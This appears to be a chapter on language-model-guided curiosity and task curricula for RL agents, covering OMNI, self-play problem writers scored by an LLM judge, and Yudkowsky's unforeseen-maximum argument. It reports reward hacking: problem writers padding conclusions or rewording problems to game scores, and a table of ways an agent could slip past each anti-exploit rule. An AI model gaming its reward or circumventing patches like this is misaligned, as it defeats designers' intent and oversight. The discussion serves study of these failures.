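A designer can instead ask a language model to judge whether each task is interesting as it comes up. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, argue that curricula based on learning progress lead agents to spend time on tasks that are learnable but dull. An agent in a kitchen, for instance, could keep arranging silverware in slightly new ways forever. They say that attempts to define interestingness with a formula have repeatedly produced perverse results, whereas language models have learned what people find interesting from their training text.

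OMNI starts from the absolute learning progress measure that Kanitscheider and colleagues used in Minecraft. It gives a language model a list of the tasks the agent already does well and asks which of the others are interesting. OMNI then multiplies the sampling weight of every boring task by 0.001. If 15 interesting and 90 boring tasks all showed equal progress, this would cut the boring tasks' share of training from 86% to 0.6%.

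The researchers tested this in three simulated worlds. Crafter is a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, where they kept 15 of the game's own tasks as the interesting ones. They added 90 boring variations, such as collecting two, three or four pieces of wood, and 1,023 tasks that always ended in failure. BabyAI is a grid of rooms where the agent follows written instructions of up to five steps. AI2-THOR is a realistic kitchen with no fixed list of tasks, so GPT-4 proposed new ones and wrote code to check whether the agent had completed them. The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs:

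| Test | Success rate that counts as learned | Random tasks | Progress alone | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, interesting and boring tasks | 20% | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter, interesting tasks only | 20% | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI | 20% | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR | 60% | 0 | 2 | 13 |

OMNI did better than progress alone even when the boring tasks counted, probably because an agent that has learned to collect wood needs little extra practice to collect three pieces. It also did better when the boring tasks were combinations of other tasks, or the same tasks in different words. Its results were almost the same as those of a version in which the researchers supplied the correct judgments.

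The Crafter result is the clearest evidence that filtering out dull tasks helps, but the researchers had created the dull tasks themselves, and these were easy to recognize. The AI2-THOR comparison is harder to interpret because the method based on progress alone chose from randomly generated tasks, most of them too difficult, while GPT-4 proposed tasks meant to be both learnable and interesting. Some of OMNI's lead there may come from better judgments of difficulty.

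*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) extended the method so that a language model also writes the simulated world and the reward for each task. A second check compares each new task with the most similar earlier ones and discards it if it isn't interestingly different. The full system produced more varied tasks than a version without the requests for interesting tasks or the second check. It also learned a larger number of interesting tasks, but a language model decided which tasks counted as interesting, so that comparison favors the full system.

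*SENSEI* (2025) applies the same idea in a new setting, using a model that understands images to guide exploration. On one game task, it needed 10 to 100 times less experience than a standard reinforcement learning method. *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (2026) shows a model a video of the agents playing and asks for an "interesting" next task that isn't too advanced. Pappalardo and colleagues object that methods of this kind evaluate tasks one at a time and don't model how training on one task affects the others. An agent could therefore get almost no practice on a dull task that prepares it for an important one.

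### Rewarding a problem writer for the judge's approval

In OMNI, the judge's ratings affect which tasks the agent practices, but the agent earns its reward only by completing them, so it gains nothing by getting the judge to rate a dull task as interesting. Zhang and colleagues expect this to change if someone trains a task generator to get high ratings from the judge, since those ratings might then stop being a good sign that a task is interesting. They suggest correcting the judge regularly with human feedback.

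Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, trained a problem writer in this way. They wanted a solver with 7 billion parameters to prove as many as possible of 3,323 theorems. For each unsolved theorem, the writer produces an easier related problem, and a language model called the Guide scores how relevant and clearly stated it is. The writer's reward is

reward = difficulty score × Guide score

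The difficulty score is 1 minus the solver's success rate, or zero if the solver always fails or the problem is among the easiest 30%. The two scores are multiplied, so the writer can't make up for an irrelevant problem by making it harder. A convoluted problem with scores of 0.75 and 0.2 earns 0.15, while a clear one with scores of 0.5 and 0.9 earns 0.45.

The researchers also trained a writer without access to the target theorems and rewarded it only with the difficulty score. It produced many hard problems that the solver could sometimes solve, but after practicing on them, the solver proved no more of the 3,323 theorems than it did with ordinary reinforcement learning. This is close to the failure that exact measurement can't detect, because the solver had plenty to learn from but none of it was useful.

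When the writer saw the target theorems but had no Guide, over 80% of its problems eventually had conclusions made of several alternatives joined by "or", compared with fewer than 10% of the original theorems. The conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the normal length. With the Guide, both measures stayed close to their values in the original theorems.

The effect on the solver was smaller. Bailey and colleagues estimate that it would eventually prove 67.1% of the theorems with the Guide and 65.5% without it, and they treat differences below 1.1 points with caution. Basing each problem on an unsolved theorem helped more than having a judge.

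### Human interest and machine learning

Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that OMNI works in practice but doubt that it will generalize, because in their view it effectively selects what a human would want to learn next. Humans and current AI systems learn in different ways and start with different knowledge, so a task that would teach a person a lot may teach a machine little. They add that a language model has no special ability to predict which data it could learn to compress, and that human intuition may be a poor guide in unexplored fields.

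The first part of this objection applies least to OMNI's tests in Crafter and BabyAI, where the teacher measured learning progress directly and the language model only judged which tasks were interesting. In the AI2-THOR kitchen, GPT-4 also had to propose tasks that the agent could learn, although the teacher still measured progress on them. OMNI-EPIC also relies on a language model to propose learnable tasks, and it adjusts tasks that the agent fails to learn.

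The concern about unexplored fields applies to all of these. If the judge in Crafter or BabyAI wrongly classified a new subject as boring, the subject's share of training would fall by a factor of about a thousand, however fast the agent was improving at it. A language model that proposes the tasks might never include the subject. Gangloff found that the language model's advantage over measurable features came from information about which results people already teach and list as landmarks. That information helps little in recognizing an important result in a subject with no textbooks.

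Language models may not choose as people do either. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared 175 people with five models from 2025 in a potion-brewing game. In each of 144 rounds, players chose one of six potions and tried to find its recipe. They then took a surprise test on all six. People gradually explored the potions and practiced what they had learned. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B succeeded more often than people during the game but did worse on the test, because they kept returning to recipes they had already found. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to human behavior, but no model fully matched it.

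Telling the models to act like human participants made little difference. However, the experiment is only indirect evidence about OMNI, because the models chose goals for themselves rather than judging which tasks people would find interesting.

### Mixing curiosity with outside reward

If the agent has an external task, the designer can use that task to judge which learning matters. In *Driven by Compression Progress*, Schmidhuber argues that an ideal agent with enough computing power would work out for itself when curiosity helps with such a task, but he proposes building curiosity in to save a real agent that computing time. He also reports that in his earlier experiments curiosity could help agents collect external reward faster.

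He justifies this by arguing that a short explanation of the past usually reflects a regularity that will continue. Newton's law of gravity compresses observations of falling apples and predicts how the next apple will fall. The argument works for regularities that recur, but not for the box's seeds, each of which explains only one string.

The designer also has to decide how much curiosity should count. With a weight β, the total reward is

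total reward = external reward + β × compression progress

Suppose the robot that earns 100 points for finding the exit of a maze could instead use the box to save 8 billion bits in the same time. The robot prefers the exit only if β is below 100/8,000,000,000, or 0.0000000125 points per bit. At that weight, learning the lamp's colors would earn 0.0000025 points, so curiosity would no longer encourage useful exploration.

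Capping the curiosity reward works better than giving it a small weight. If curiosity can add at most 10 points per trip through the maze, the robot won't give up a 100-point exit for those points. But the robot may still get them from the box, which yields them faster than the maze does.

The designer can also phase curiosity out. Suppose β starts at 1 and halves every 1,000 trips, and that learning about a lamp saves the robot 200 bits but delays it, which loses it 10 points. The lamp stops being worth the delay after about 4,300 trips, but the box remains more attractive than the exit until about trip 26,300. The schedule ends useful curiosity long before it ends wasteful curiosity. If the robot could double the box's output every 500 trips, the box would become more attractive over time, until the strings reached the limit of what the robot's sensors could take in.

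### Yudkowsky's unforeseen maximum

Each of these safeguards leaves another way to earn reward without learning anything useful. Yudkowsky argues that designers should expect this from any simple criterion. They propose a goal because the best options they can think of score highly on it, but a powerful AI may find a terrible option that scores even higher. He calls such an option an unforeseen maximum. In his example, a designer tells an AI to produce smiles, hoping that it will make people happy, and it turns everything within reach into tiny smiling faces. He uses Schmidhuber's proposal as a real case.

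Designers can miss such an option because they look for attractive plans, as with the encrypted strings. Testing may also miss it, because an AI under development may not yet be able to carry out the harmful plan.

The argument also depends on the claim that human values are complicated. If they are, the outcome that maximizes a short formula is unlikely to be the one people value most. Yudkowsky compares expecting a match to expecting a 1,000-byte program to print the text of *Hamlet*.

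Designers can add a rule against each bad option, but he expects the agent to turn to the most similar option that the rule doesn't cover. For compression progress, this might go as follows:

| Rule | What the agent could do next |
|---|---|
| No reward for the output of known pseudorandom generators | Write a new generator |
| No reward for data the agent produced | Get another machine to produce the data |
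| No reward outside approved subjects | Hide the strings in photographs of faces |
| No reward for the last bit of each color value | Hide the strings in the arrangement of the background |

Experiments on models that write problems give the argument some support. For example, R-Zero's penalty for similar wording led its writer to reword the same problems. Bailey and colleagues say they saw their writer's problems get worse only because they trained for longer than earlier studies did, which fits Yudkowsky's warning that short tests can miss such failures.

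But their experiment also shows that patches can work for some time. They wrote the Guide's instructions by looking through the problems generated in a long trial run and adding a rule against each flaw they found. These instructions were fairly simple and kept the problems close to normal throughout the main run. Bailey and colleagues still expect that a fixed Guide won't be enough for the hardest problems. Yudkowsky's argument implies that a sufficiently capable agent will get around a patch, but it gives no estimate of how long that will take.

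### Curiosity as a training aid

The natural reply, which fits Schmidhuber's 2008 paper, is that a curiosity reward doesn't have to be an agent's whole goal. If the reward is a training aid, it doesn't matter that nobody wants the behavior that would maximize it, as long as the agent never gets close to that behavior and the designer judges the result by something else.

A designer could make this exact by keeping a record of all the curiosity reward the agent receives and subtracting the total at the end of its life. Without discounting, the agent's lifetime reward is then

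external reward + curiosity reward − curiosity reward = external reward

so the best plan is the same as it would be without curiosity, even if the agent has access to the box. The early rewards can still help a learning algorithm that hasn't yet found any external reward.

This works only if the agent takes the final deduction into account. An agent that plans far enough ahead to do so has no reason to use the box, but it also gets no extra motivation from curiosity. If it plans less far ahead, curiosity motivates it to explore, but also motivates it just as much to use the box.

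The designer can avoid this problem by using progress only to select tasks, as OMNI does, so that the agent never receives a curiosity reward. The designer could also use curiosity to train the compressor, then discard the controller and train a new one on external reward alone. The new controller would never have been rewarded for curiosity, but it would still use a compressor trained on whatever data the old controller had chosen. If the old controller had spent its time at the box, the compressor would mostly store seeds, which would be of little use to a robot looking for the exit.
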